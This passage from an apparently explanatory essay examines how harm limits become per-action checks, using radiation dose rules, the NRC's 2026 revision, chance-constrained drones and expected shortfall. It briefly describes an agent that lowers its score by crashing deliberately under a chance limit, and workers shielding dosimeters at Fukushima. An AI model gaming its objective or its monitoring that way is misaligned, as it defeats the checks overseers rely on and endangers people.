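|---|---|---|---|---|---|
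| 1 | 2.9 | A, B and C | 7 | 22 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 3.2 | A | 3 | 10 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 3.1 | A | 3 | 10 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 3.0 | A | 3 | 10 | −0.1 |

On day 5 the price returns to 2.9 and the cycle starts again. The price never settles, but over the four days the cost averages exactly 4 and the benefit averages 13, which is the highest benefit possible under an average limit.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm works in a similar way. It alternates one small improvement of the policy with one adjustment of the price, then outputs a mixture of all the policies it has tried. The mixture is necessary because in some examples the individual policies never converge. It may still exceed the limit slightly, by an amount at most proportional to log *T*/√*T* after *T* rounds. Going from 100 rounds to 10,000 cuts this bound to a fifth.

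They also give an upper bound on the price. If doing nothing causes no harm, the right price is at most the greatest conceivable benefit divided by the harm limit. In the example, that is 22/4 = 5.5, so higher prices don't need to be tried.

Days with a cost of 7 do no damage in a simulation, but they do harm if the agent learns the price while doing real work. An adjustable price also makes the check depend on history again, because what the agent did yesterday affects what it may do today.

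### Whether past harm should count

A fixed price ignores everything the agent has done before, and there is a good argument that it should. If the total harm from a dose *D* is *kD*, an additional dose *d* causes

$$k(D+d) - kD = kd ,$$

whatever *D* was. Two identical actions with identical benefits then deserve the same answer, even if one comes at the beginning of the year and the other comes after a hundred similar ones. A running balance may allow the first and refuse the second. If the second is worth its harm, refusing it is a mistake. If it isn't, the first should not have passed either.

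The argument applies when the designer set the limit only to keep harm down, not when the limit represents something scarce, such as fuel.

A fixed price per unit of dose also fails if harm is not proportional to the total. If harm grows with the square of the dose, the first unit causes 1 unit of harm and the tenth causes 100 − 81 = 19. A threshold is the extreme case, where a dose does nothing until the total reaches some level and then the next small addition does serious damage. In either case, the price would have to depend on the running total, so the check would need a record of past doses.

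Fairness to individuals is a separate reason to keep a record. The sum *kD* is the same whoever bears the harm. In a nuclear plant, the employer gains from getting a job done cheaply, while the worker receives the dose. If the only control were a price on dose, the employer could give every profitable job to the same person, and each job would pass. A limit on that person's total dose prevents this even if harm is exactly proportional to dose.

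Uncertainty is another reason to keep a record. Suppose the designer believes each unit of dose does *k* units of harm, but it actually does 3*k*. A price based on *k* lets through too many actions and puts no upper bound on the total harm, while a cap of *B* units of dose still limits the harm to 3*kB*. The record can also reveal the mistake. If the designer expected an agent to cause 2 units of harm by noon and it has caused 8, the estimates for its remaining actions are probably too low as well. The past harm is evidence about how bad the next action will be, even though it doesn't make that action worse.

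A price works better for reducing total harm, while a running balance protects individuals and limits the damage if the price is wrong. Radiation protection uses prices, running balances and fixed shares.

### Three layers of radiation protection

Radiation protection specialists measure dose in sieverts, a unit that adjusts for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches. A millisievert (mSv) is a thousandth of a sievert. American rules use the rem, which equals 10 mSv.

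The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), the main advisory body, bases its recommendations on three principles. Any exposure must do more good than harm, no individual's dose may exceed the limits, and protection must keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account. The last principle is widely known as ALARA.

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, describes both the international system and its own version in its proposed rule *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). Together, the two systems contain all three ways of converting a limit into a check.

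| Conversion | Use in radiation protection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running balance | Dose limit for each person | ICRP limit for workers: 20 mSv a year averaged over five years, and no more than 50 mSv in any one year |
| Fixed share | Lower constraint for each source | American constraint on a facility's air emissions: 0.1 mSv a year, a tenth of the 1 mSv limit for a member of the public |
| Price on harm | Reducing dose as far as is reasonable | American value of 5,200 dollars for each person-rem avoided |

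The limit for a worker has two windows, one year and five years. A worker who receives 50 mSv in the first year has 50 mSv left for the next four, because the five-year limit is 100 mSv. The effect of that limit depends on whether the five years roll forward or restart in fixed blocks. With fixed blocks, a worker could receive 50 mSv in each of the last two years of one block and the first two years of the next, for a total of 200 mSv in four years.

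The United States kept a limit of 50 mSv a year instead of adopting the five-year average, so a worker is permitted 250 mSv in five years. The NRC chose this figure in 1991, when it last made major changes to its limits, so that a worker's risk of dying from radiation-induced cancer would be about the same as the risk of dying at work in other industries. That is a judgement about a fair risk for one person, so it makes sense to add up that person's dose.

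**The constraint for a source** removes the need to measure the total dose of everyone who lives near several facilities, which nobody can do. If each of ten facilities gives its most exposed neighbour at most 0.1 mSv, even someone who was the most exposed neighbour of all ten would stay within 1 mSv. Most facilities use only a small part of their share. Environmental Protection Agency studies of 412 facilities found that air emissions from most of them gave no one more than 0.01 mSv a year, and none gave anyone more than 0.1 mSv.

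The price applies to collective dose, the sum of everyone's individual doses. Ten workers who receive 10 mSv each have a collective dose of 100 person-mSv, or 10 person-rem. The NRC's value is 5,200 dollars per person-rem in 2014 prices, or 520 dollars per person-mSv. The NRC calculates this figure by multiplying the value people place on small reductions in their risk of death by the cancer risk per unit of dose. Elsewhere, the NRC uses a risk of 5 in 10,000 per rem, which would imply about 10.4 million dollars for each death avoided.

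Suppose a shield costs 40,000 dollars. If it saves 20 workers 3 mSv each, it avoids 60 person-mSv, worth 31,200 dollars, and the plant can reasonably do without it. If it saves them 5 mSv each, the benefit is 52,000 dollars and the plant should install it. This comparison applies only below the individual dose limits, so a plant can't justify giving someone 80 mSv by showing that the shielding would have been expensive.

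A common price also prevents waste. According to the NRC, American plants differ widely in how much they will spend to avoid a unit of dose, and their figures are generally far above the official one. Suppose one plant will spend up to $20,000 to avoid a person-rem and another will spend only up to $5,200. Moving $20,000 of dose-reduction spending from the first plant to the second would add about one person-rem at the first and avoid almost four at the second.

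### How strong the evidence for proportional harm is

All of this depends on the linear no-threshold model, under which cancer risk is proportional to dose down to zero. The NRC calls it the most appropriate model available, but the direct evidence comes from much higher doses than most workers receive. The ICRP finds that cancer risk among atomic-bomb survivors is proportional to dose down to about 100 milligrays, which for gamma rays is roughly 100 mSv. Below that, chance variation increasingly hides any effect.

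About 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers. Among 10,000 people who each receive 10 mSv, the model predicts that the radiation would add five deaths to the roughly 2,000 expected without it. Chance alone would typically move the total by about 40 in either direction, so a study of this size couldn't detect the five.

The NRC considers it unlikely that there is a dose below which radiation doesn't cause cancer, and cites a 2020 analysis that puts any such threshold at no more than 10 mSv. In 2021 it rejected petitions to abandon the linear no-threshold model. Some of the petitioners' arguments relied on the claim that low doses are beneficial.

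Some other effects, such as skin damage, do have a threshold, and the NRC limits skin dose to below the level at which damage begins. It is less clear whether the NRC's annual limit for the lens of the eye prevents clouding. The ICRP puts the threshold for clouding at about 500 milligrays, and the NRC notes that its limit of 150 mSv a year is less than half of that. But if damage to the lens accumulates from year to year, four years at the limit would total 600 mSv and cross the threshold. Whether an annual limit is enough therefore depends on how well the lens recovers between exposures. Some research also suggests that cataracts may have no threshold.

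### Administrative levels and dosimeter alarms

Workplaces turn a legal limit of 50 mSv a year into smaller checks, because an annual limit is not much use to a supervisor deciding whether to send someone into a room that afternoon.

Many employers set administrative levels below the legal limit. A plant might, for example, use a level of 20 mSv a year and require a manager's approval for anyone who would exceed it. The gap leaves room for a badge that the laboratory hasn't read yet, a dose from another employer or a job that takes longer than planned. Managers review work that would exceed the level instead of automatically refusing it, so an urgent job can still go ahead.

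The next check comes before each job, when staff measure the radiation in the work area, estimate the dose the worker will receive and compare it with the worker's remaining allowance. The estimated dose is a reservation, like the amount a budget system sets aside before a model call.

During the job, an electronic dosimeter adds up the worker's dose and sounds an alarm at a preset level. That level has to be below the dose allowed for the job, because the worker will receive more radiation on the way out. If the allowance is 2 mSv, the dose rate is 6 mSv an hour and leaving takes five minutes, the worker receives 0.5 mSv while leaving, so the alarm should sound at 1.5 mSv or earlier.

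An alarm on the accumulated dose can come too late if the radiation is stronger than expected. At 60 mSv an hour, the same five-minute exit adds 5 mSv, so a worker who leaves when the alarm sounds at 1.5 mSv receives 6.5 mSv in total. Dosimeters therefore usually have a second alarm for the dose rate, which would sound as soon as the worker reached the stronger field.

American rules require a plant to monitor a worker individually only if it expects the worker to receive more than 5 mSv in the year, a tenth of the 50 mSv limit. The threshold in effect gives each plant a fixed share of the worker's limit. As long as the forecasts are right, someone could work at ten plants in a year without being monitored and still stay within the limit.

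### Ten workers at 10 millisieverts, or one at 100

Suppose a repair involves a total dose of 100 mSv. If ten workers share the dose equally, each receives 10 mSv, which is within both the American annual limit and the ICRP's. If one worker receives the whole dose, that worker exceeds both limits.

On the linear model, at 5 fatal cancers in 10,000 per rem, a worker who does the whole job has a 0.5 percent chance of a fatal cancer from it. If ten workers split the dose equally, each has a 0.05 percent chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.005 in both cases, so the limit spreads the risk among more workers without reducing the total.

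The limit is still useful. A 0.5 percent risk is a lot to ask of one person for one repair, while ten people may reasonably accept 0.05 percent each. Sharing the dose also protects against errors in the model. If there were a threshold at 10 mSv, ten doses of 10 mSv would do no harm, but a single dose of 100 mSv still would.

Sharing the work can also increase the total dose. Suppose each worker receives another 1 mSv while walking in and out. One worker then receives 101 mSv, while ten workers receive 11 mSv each, or 110 in total. An agent that checks only individual limits would choose the second plan, although it increases the expected harm by about 9 percent. Pricing the dose accounts for this by adding 4,680 dollars to the cost of the second plan for the extra 9 person-mSv. The ICRP's principle of optimisation also covers both the number of people exposed and the size of their doses.

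The NRC confirms that plants bring in additional workers, mostly during maintenance, to keep individual doses below the limit. It argues that the extra cost and time can be out of proportion to the risk.

### The lead-covered dosimeters at Fukushima

Every check that uses a running balance depends on the record of past doses, and a worker who reaches the limit may lose the job. In December 2011, an executive of Build-Up, a subcontractor at the damaged Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, had workers cover their dosimeters with lead. The newspaper Asahi Shimbun revealed this in July 2012. It reported that he told reluctant workers they would otherwise soon use up their 50 mSv for the year and be unable to continue working.

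The lead shielded the instrument but not the worker. If a cover stopped 30 percent of the radiation, someone with a recorded dose of 50 mSv would have received about 71 mSv. The alarm would also sound too late, so the cover would defeat both the annual limit and the check during the job.

Employers would still be tempted to cheat on readings if a price replaced the limit. An employer paying 520 dollars for each recorded millisievert would gain from a lower reading on every job, whereas a limit rewards cheating mainly when a worker is close to it. One safeguard is to compare each reading with colleagues' readings from the same room and with separate measurements of the area, although the comparison with colleagues fails if the whole team uses covers.

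### Whether a patient's past scans should count

Dose limits don't apply to patients. A doctor is supposed to order a scan if its expected benefit outweighs its risk, which is the price rule without an explicit price. Hospitals can now add up a patient's dose over many years, and specialists disagree about whether that total should influence the next decision.

In 2021, three American professional bodies representing medical physicists, radiologists and radiation safety specialists jointly said that doctors should not consider the dose from earlier scans when deciding whether to order another. They said the decision should rest on clinical grounds, including what earlier images showed. The linear model supports this position, because under it a 10 mSv CT scan adds about 0.05 percentage points to the patient's risk of fatal cancer, whether it is the first scan or the eleventh. Refusing the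 eleventh scan would not undo the risk from the first ten, and it might leave a treatable illness undiscovered.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, however, has called for closer attention to patients who have many scans. In a 2020 study of 2.5 million CT patients, Madan Rehani and colleagues found that about 1.3 percent had accumulated at least 100 mSv within a few years.

The case for ignoring past dose is stronger for patients than for workers. A patient receives both the benefit and the harm, so there is no need to protect one person from bearing risks for others. A patient's history may still matter for reasons that don't depend on the accumulated dose. A recent image might make a new one unnecessary, and a patient who will need many more scans might do better with a method that uses no radiation. The total is more useful to the hospital. If many of its patients are above 100 mSv,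 its scanners may use more radiation than necessary or its doctors may order too many scans.

### The American revision

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and ALARA, and to consider "determinate" limits instead. Under such limits, a dose would either pass or fail, with no duty to reduce it further. The NRC published its proposal in July 2026.

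The NRC declined to rely on pass-or-fail limits alone. Such a limit makes sense if doses below it are harmless, but the NRC found no scientific consensus on a dose below which radiation doesn't cause cancer, so it kept the linear model. However, it proposes to remove ALARA from its regulations, arguing that plants have come to treat any available dose reduction as compulsory, however small or expensive.

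The replacement is a "graded approach", in which protective measures become stricter as expected doses rise. Existing rules require training for workers above 1 mSv a year and individual monitoring above 5 mSv. To decide on further measures, a plant could use the price of 5,200 dollars per person-rem, which would in effect replace the vague word "reasonably". The regulator would accept a plant's decision to skip any measure that costs more than this per person-rem avoided, as long as doses stayed within the limits.

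For the public, the price would apply only from 0.25 mSv a year upwards. Planned guidance would accept that plants don't analyse smaller doses, which in effect sets their price at zero. Small individual doses can add up to a large total. In an extreme case, a million people who each received 0.2 mSv a year would have a collective dose of 20,000 person-rem a year. Under the linear model, each year of exposure would lead to ten expected deaths, and avoiding it would be worth 104 million dollars at the NRC's own price. The study of 412 facilities found that actual releases are usually far smaller, but the rule would not require anyone to calculate the total.

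The proposal also raises the constraint on a facility's emissions from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv a year. Four facilities, instead of ten, could then use up a neighbour's entire dose limit. A facility that exceeded the new constraint would have to report its releases and consider remedies. If no remedy was worth its cost, the facility could propose a higher constraint for itself, below the public limit.

**The limit for workers** would stay at 50 mSv a year, but a plant could let a worker exceed it by using allowance left over from the most recent five years, up to a total of 100 mSv in one year. The amount available is 5 × 50 = 250 mSv minus the worker's dose in the current year and the previous four. A worker with no dose in the last four years could therefore receive 100 mSv this year and still have 150 mSv available next year, enough for a second year at 100. One worker could then do the whole repair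 in the earlier example, receiving in one year the dose the ICRP allows over five.

The NRC reasons that workers who received less than the limit took a smaller risk than regulators had judged acceptable, so they can safely take the rest later. That reasoning is sound if the purpose is to limit one person's total risk, but it doesn't show that the additional exposure is worthwhile. On the linear model, an extra 50 mSv adds 0.25 percentage points to the worker's risk of fatal cancer, whether or not the worker has unused allowance. The proposal therefore requires plants to apply the graded approach to these exposures too. Plants must also inform the worker of the risks and approve the dose in writing beforehand.

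A similar exemption has existed since 1991, but no plant has ever reported using it. It requires the plant to determine a worker's lifetime dose, and the NRC partly blames this paperwork for the lack of use. The new version requires records for only five years. Counting dose over a longer period protects the worker better, but only if employers can keep the records at a reasonable cost.

Another change removes the limit on the dose rate in areas open to the public, currently 0.02 mSv in any hour. The NRC considers this limit unnecessary because the annual limit of 1 mSv already protects people, and receiving all of it at once would make little difference to health. That follows from the linear model. But members of the public don't wear dosimeters, so nobody tracks their total dose. An inspector can check an hourly limit with one instrument in one afternoon, and at 0.02 mSv per hour it takes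 50 hours to reach the annual limit.

Reactions have focused on whether doses will rise. In *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, McDermott (2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the standards for workers and the public are not changing. The annual figures stay the same, but the dose that a worker with unused allowance may receive in a year does not. In *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, Pappas (2026) notes that people near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses than they do now. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that Chanese Forté, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, accuses the government of putting the wishes of the executive and industry ahead of scientific evidence.

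The NRC's draft analysis estimates that the changes would save industry, states and the NRC a total of about 10.5 million dollars a year. At the NRC's own price of 5,200 dollars per person-rem, that equals the value of avoiding about 2,000 person-rem a year, or roughly one expected death from cancer. If the changes raised collective dose by more than that, the harm would outweigh the estimated savings. This comparison leaves out inflation since 2014 and any benefits the NRC could not quantify, such as faster construction of reactors. Existing plants could keep their current practices, so their doses need not rise.

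Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, give 31 August 2026 as the deadline for public comments. ANS's *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA* explains that the NRC must respond to significant comments when it issues the final rule. According to McDermott, the NRC expected in July to finish within months, and the Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA. In October the NRC completed its first major change to reactor regulations under the executive order, on a different subject. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026) reports that the change lets companies support their licence applications with data from government demonstration reactors.

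## Limits on probability and on extreme loss

A dosimeter shows how much of the annual radiation dose limit a worker has used, but no instrument does this for a limit on the probability of harm, because a risk that ends without harm leaves nothing to measure.

Suppose a delivery drone is allowed at most a 1 percent chance of crashing on a mission. Its plan carries a 0.5 percent risk in each half, and the drone has completed the first half safely. A faster route for the second half has a 1 percent risk. May the drone take it?

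If the drone always flies this route after completing the first half, its chance of crashing somewhere on the mission, judged before take-off, is 1 − 0.995 × 0.99 ≈ 1.5 percent, which breaks the limit. One could still argue that the drone may fly it, because the first half is over and the chance of a crash from now on is exactly 1 percent. The limit would let a new drone starting from this point fly the same route.

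### Refunding survived risk

The fast route fits the limit only if the drone gets back the 0.5 percent it risked in the first half. The refund it can justify is much smaller. If *p* is the risk in the second half, the whole mission stays within the limit when

$$1 - 0.995\,(1-p) \le 0.01 ,$$

which gives *p* ≤ 0.5025 percent. The drone gains the extra 0.0025 percentage points because it flies the second half only if it survives the first.

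A full refund after every stage has the same effect as resetting the limit for each batch of payments. The drone could take a 1 percent risk at every stage, so the sum of the risks would have no upper bound, and the chance that it had crashed would reach 63 percent after 100 stages. More frequent checks make this worse, because a drone that gets a refund every minute can take sixty times as many 1 percent risks as one that gets a refund every hour.

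The mistake is easy to miss because each check correctly calculates the risk of the remaining flight. But the plan that passed the check before take-off had a 0.5 percent risk in the second half, and the drone then followed a different plan. If the original plan had included the fast route, it would have failed that check.

Drones still need to change their plans when conditions change. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, give a rule that preserves the guarantee. At each change, they compare the new plan with the old one from the drone's current position. The new plan's chance of success must be at least γ times the old plan's, where γ is at most 1. If the first plan succeeds with probability $S_0$ and the drone can change its plan at steps 1 to *N* − 1, the mission succeeds with a probability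 of at least

$$S_0 \times \gamma_1 \times \gamma_2 \times \dots \times \gamma_{N-1} .$$

If every γ is 1, changing plans never makes the mission less safe. If the first plan has a 99.5 percent chance of success, the drone could use γ = 0.9995 for ten changes and still have a 99 percent chance. The drone can always satisfy the rule by keeping its old plan.

In the example, the first plan's chance of success was 0.995² = 99.0025 percent, which leaves almost no room to reduce it. Switching to the fast route would require γ = 0.99/0.995 ≈ 0.995 and would lower the chance of success to 98.5 percent.

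These calculations need the second-half risk for a drone that has survived the first half, which may differ from the average risk at that stage. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) draws this distinction for AI agents that work on computer security. Its result on dividing a risk budget assumes a bound on each step's error rate given that no earlier step failed. Standard calibration doesn't provide this, and the paper leaves verifying the bound to future work.

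### What a limit judged at the start allows later

A limit judged at the start can also be too permissive later in the mission. Suppose the first half is free of risk, but on one day in ten a storm arrives before the second half. The drone's plan is to fly on regardless, with a crash risk of 0.1 percent in calm weather and 9.1 percent in a storm. Before take-off, the risk is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 9.1 = 1 \text{ percent},$$

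so the plan meets the limit. Once the storm arrives, the plan requires the drone to accept nine times that risk.

Wang and Gros prove that a mission's remaining chance of success stays constant on average over all the ways the mission can unfold, counting failed missions as zero. If each mission starts with a 1 percent chance of a crash, an operator who flies thousands of missions can therefore expect about 1 percent of them to crash. But that average doesn't protect someone at home under the flight path during a storm, when a crash may be much more likely.

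Expected-cost limits have the same weakness, as the example of quiet and busy days showed, and the harm in a single run can be far larger than in that example. A policy that causes 10,000 units of harm once in a thousand runs, and none otherwise, meets an expected-cost limit of 10 units per run.

Discounting gives later events less weight, so an agent that is certain to fail eventually can still satisfy a discounted safety limit. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an agent that is sure to survive a number of steps and sure to fail afterwards. With 500 safe steps and a discount factor of 0.99, its discounted chance of survival is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3 percent, so it would meet a 99 percent survival requirement.

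Under a chance limit, an agent can sometimes score better by crashing on purpose. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, point out that designers usually minimise a quantity such as battery use, averaged over all runs, including the failed ones. A drone stops using charge when it crashes. If a safe flight uses 100 units, a drone that deliberately crashes at take-off on 1 percent of its missions lowers its average to 99 and still meets a 1 percent limit on crashes. They therefore minimise the average over the safe runs only.

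### Limits that hold after every history

The stricter model that Gan and Mandal propose, which bounds the expected remaining cost after every history, rules out such costly continuations. This subprocess-constrained Markov decision process gives each state *s* a threshold θ(*s*) and requires

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, c(s_k,a_k) \;\middle|\; h\right] \le \theta(s_t)$$

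for every history *h* that the agent could reach under its policy π. The history is everything that has happened up to step *t*, and γ is now the discount factor. One of their examples is a robot that enters a narrow passage near people. Its collision risk from there on should be low, whatever the average was when it set out.

This does not give the agent back any of its risk allowance, because the thresholds apply to a single policy that the designer fixes in advance. Any risk the agent plans to take later already counts at the start.

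A small example from the paper shows that the agent may need to remember where it came from. In a version with a hospital robot, each trip starts at the children's ward or the warehouse with equal probability, and both lead to the same corridor. There the robot can take a shortcut, which gives one unit of reward and one unit of expected harm, or a longer route, which gives neither. The threshold is 0 at the ward and 1 at the warehouse and in the corridor.

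A stationary policy, which depends only on the current state, must treat every robot in the corridor alike. If it ever uses the shortcut, trips from the ward have an expected harm above 0, so it must always take the longer way and earns nothing. A policy with memory can reserve the shortcut for trips from the warehouse. It then earns one unit on half of all trips, one step after the start, so its expected reward is γ/2.

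Designers might accept the lower reward of a stationary policy because it is simpler, but finding the best one is NP-hard. Gan and Mandal prove this even for approximate solutions that may slightly exceed the thresholds. Their proof translates a logic puzzle into a decision process. The puzzle is to assign true or false to each variable so that a list of conditions, each involving three variables, is satisfied. Each variable becomes a state with two actions, which the agent can reach from any condition that mentions the variable. A stationary policy acts the same way in that state whichever condition the agent came from, so choosing the policy's actions amounts to finding one set of values that satisfies all the conditions.

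Allowing memory makes the problem easier, which is surprising because the number of possible histories grows exponentially. The algorithm, called value-set iteration, calculates which pairs of expected reward and expected cost are achievable from each state:

1. Give each state a set large enough to contain every possible pair.
2. Remove pairs whose cost is above the state's threshold. Also remove pairs that the agent can't produce by choosing an action, possibly at random, and then achieving a pair from the next state's set.
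3. Repeat step 2 until the sets stop changing.
4. Choose the pair with the highest reward at the starting state as the target. After each action, replace it with the matching pair for the new state.

The agent needs to store only its current target, which consists of two numbers. The target cost can rise after bad luck and fall after good luck, like the balance under the corrected update in the parcel example.

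Gan and Mandal round the pairs to a grid so that the procedure finishes. For a fixed discount factor, the procedure then runs in polynomial time, and the designer can make both the loss of reward and the overrun of each threshold as small as desired. An instance with four states and five actions took 37 rounds. The method requires a known model of the environment, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of separate costs.

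Requiring a risk threshold to hold after every history can also be too strict. Suppose one flight in a million meets a storm in which even the safest continuation has a 2 percent crash risk. A threshold of 1 percent then rules out every take-off, although these storms add almost nothing to the total risk.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

A drone either crashes or doesn't, but financial losses and many other harms vary in size. Banks use two measures to describe the high end of a range of losses.

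- **Value at risk** at the 95 percent level is the smallest amount that the loss stays within at least 95 percent of the time.
- **Expected shortfall** at the 95 percent level is the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases. Many authors call it conditional value at risk, or CVaR.

For a loss *L* and a level β, such as 0.95, the definitions are

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\beta(L) = \min\{x : \Pr(L \le x) \ge \beta\}, \qquad \mathrm{ES}_\beta(L) = \frac{1}{1-\beta}\int_\beta^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u(L)\,du .$$

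*Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making* (Delage, 2025) illustrates value at risk and expected shortfall with a skewed cost distribution whose mean is 2.72. The 95 percent value at risk is 7.5, so one cost in 20 is higher than that. Those higher costs average 9, which is the expected shortfall.

Value at risk can miss a danger that builds up over several actions. Suppose an agent takes two actions with independent outcomes, each with a 4 percent chance of losing 100 dollars and otherwise losing nothing.

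| | One action | Both actions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any loss | 4 percent | 1 − 0.96² = 7.84 percent |
| 95 percent value at risk | 0 dollars | 100 dollars |
| 95 percent expected shortfall | 80 dollars | 103.20 dollars |

One action has a 96 percent chance of losing nothing, so its value at risk is zero. For two actions together, that chance falls to 92.16 percent and the value at risk rises to 100 dollars. A check that requires each action to have a value at risk of zero would allow both, and would also allow a hundred such actions, with an average total loss of 400 dollars. Like a chance limit, the check also ignores how large each loss is.

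Expected shortfall accounts for the size of the loss. For one action, the worst 5 percent of cases consist of 4 percent that lose 100 dollars and 1 percent that lose nothing, for an average loss of 80 dollars. For both actions together, the worst 5 percent consist of 0.16 percent that lose 200 dollars and 4.84 percent that lose 100 dollars.

The expected shortfall of a total loss is never more than the sum of the individual expected shortfalls. This property, called subadditivity, is one of four that define a coherent risk measure. It lets a designer divide a limit on the total into fixed shares. If ten actions each have an expected shortfall of at most 10 dollars, the expected shortfall of their total loss is at most 100 dollars, whether or not the losses are related. Value at risk lacks this property, since two actions can each have a value at risk of 0 while their total has a value at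 risk of 100 dollars.

### When every step passes and the total fails

The shares guarantee the limit if the designer judges every action at the start. The guarantee can fail with a one-step check, which judges an action just before the agent takes it, when the agent already knows how earlier events turned out.

Expected shortfall at the 90 percent level is the average loss in the worst tenth of cases. Suppose the limit on it is 10 dollars, and the assistant's task depends on a coin toss. After heads, the assistant must pay a 10 dollar fee. After tails, it takes an action with a 1 percent chance of losing 100 dollars. The fee is certain, so its expected shortfall is 10 dollars. The worst tenth of cases after tails consists of 1 percent that lose 100 dollars and 9 percent that lose nothing, which also averages 10 dollars, so the check passes after either result.

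Before the toss, however, half a percent of all cases lose 100 dollars and 50 percent lose 10. The expected shortfall is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 100 + 9.5 \times 10}{10} = 14.5 \text{ dollars}.$$

The harmless cases after tails had kept the average down. In the worst tenth overall, cases with a 10-dollar fee take their place.

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, note that the expected shortfall of a total doesn't break down into one for each step. They recall a formula that offers a way around this. For losses, it is

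$$\mathrm{ES}_\beta(L) = \min_y \left\{\, y + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(L-y,\,0)]}{1-\beta} \right\}.$$

To keep the 95 percent expected shortfall of a total within 100 dollars, a designer could set *y* to 80 and require the expected amount by which the total exceeds 80 dollars to be at most 1 dollar, since 80 + 1/0.05 = 100. This is an ordinary expected-cost limit, which the agent can check step by step using the corrected budget update. The agent has to track its losses so far, because a new loss counts only if it leaves the total above 80 dollars.

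### Time consistency and nested measures

An agent that recalculates expected shortfall at every step may abandon its plans. Suppose an assistant is set to minimise the average cost of the worst tenth of cases. A delivery has a 10 percent chance of being late and otherwise costs nothing extra. If it is late, the assistant can pay a courier 50 dollars or wait, with a 10 percent chance of a 400-dollar penalty.

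Before the delivery date, the worst tenth of cases are exactly those in which the delivery is late. In those cases, paying the courier costs 50 dollars and waiting costs 40 dollars on average, so the assistant plans to wait. If the delivery is late, the assistant recalculates using only the late cases. In the worst tenth of those, waiting always brings the 400-dollar penalty, so it pays the courier instead.

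*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) defines a policy as time consistent if, at every stage and given what has happened so far, the rest of the policy is still optimal. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) compares three ways of applying expected shortfall over time, and only the one that recalculates with the same level at each stage is inconsistent.

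| Method | Plan before the delivery date | Choice when the delivery is late |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: judge the worst tenth anew at each stage | Wait | Pay the courier |
| Precommitted: always judge from the start | Wait | Wait |
| Nested: include the later assessment in the earlier one | Pay the courier | Pay the courier |

The precommitted assistant keeps a record of a late delivery, which already puts it in the worst tenth of outcomes. It then minimises the average loss over all outcomes still possible, so the share of the distribution it considers grows from 10 percent to 100 percent.

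A nested measure starts at the last step. It calculates the expected shortfall of that step, treats the result as a certain cost, and then calculates the expected shortfall of the step before:

$$\rho_{\text{nested}}(L) = \mathrm{ES}\big(\,\mathrm{ES}(L \mid \text{first step})\,\big).$$

Waiting therefore counts as 400 dollars from the beginning, and the courier counts as 50. The assistant plans to pay the courier and has no reason to change that plan.

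This consistency can require severe caution. The penalty would occur in only one case in a hundred, but waiting scores as badly under the nested measure as a certain penalty would, because the measure is based on the worst tenth of the worst tenth of cases. Over ten steps, the same calculation can depend on only the worst one in ten billion cases.

A nested measure can also be less strict than the same measure applied to the total. In the coin-toss example, the expected shortfall is 10 dollars after either result, so the nested value is also 10, but the expected shortfall of the total is 14.50. A limit on a nested measure therefore doesn't guarantee the same limit on the total. Delage says the main drawback of nested measures is that they are hard to interpret, and Li, Zhong and Brandeau object in *Quantile Markov Decision Processes* (2017) that the nested value has no clear relation to the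 total.

### The case for each standard

A limit judged from the start of a mission controls how often disasters happen over many missions, which is what most people mean by "a 1 percent chance of a crash". But it can lead an agent to take larger risks after a bad start.

Li and colleagues give the example of a gambler who wins or loses 50 dollars and then chooses between two fair bets, one for 20 dollars and one for 100. A gambler who maximises the 40 percent quantile of the final result, a form of value at risk for gains, takes the small bet after winning and the large one after losing. Compared with always taking the small bet, this halves the chance of ending with a loss, from 50 to 25 percent, but raises the largest possible loss from 70 to 150 dollars. Li and colleagues present this as sensible, because a gambler who has lost 50 dollars can't break even with the small bet, but the same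 behaviour would be alarming in an agent that can harm others.

Limits that apply after every history prevent this and protect people who are exposed only in certain situations, such as those in the robot's narrow passage. They suit cases where the agent can always stop or retreat at little risk. A designer can combine them with a limit set from the start. The risk the drone took in the first half of its flight would then still count toward the limit from the start, and the drone would also have to land if a storm made the rest of the flight too dangerous.

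Nested measures are most useful for an agent that will replan at every step regardless of its designer's intentions, because they keep its later choices consistent with the plan the designer examined. The agent also doesn't need to track past losses. Li and colleagues consider this a fault, since a gambler using a nested measure would make the same second bet after a win as after a loss.

Economists have debated a more general form of the refund puzzle. Peter Hammond defended consequentialism, the view that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* (Gul and Lantto, 1990) quotes Mark Machina's reply that a risk someone has borne without harm is gone in the sense of "having been consumed", not in the sense of being irrelevant. On Machina's view, the drone has used up its 0.5 percent even though nothing happened.

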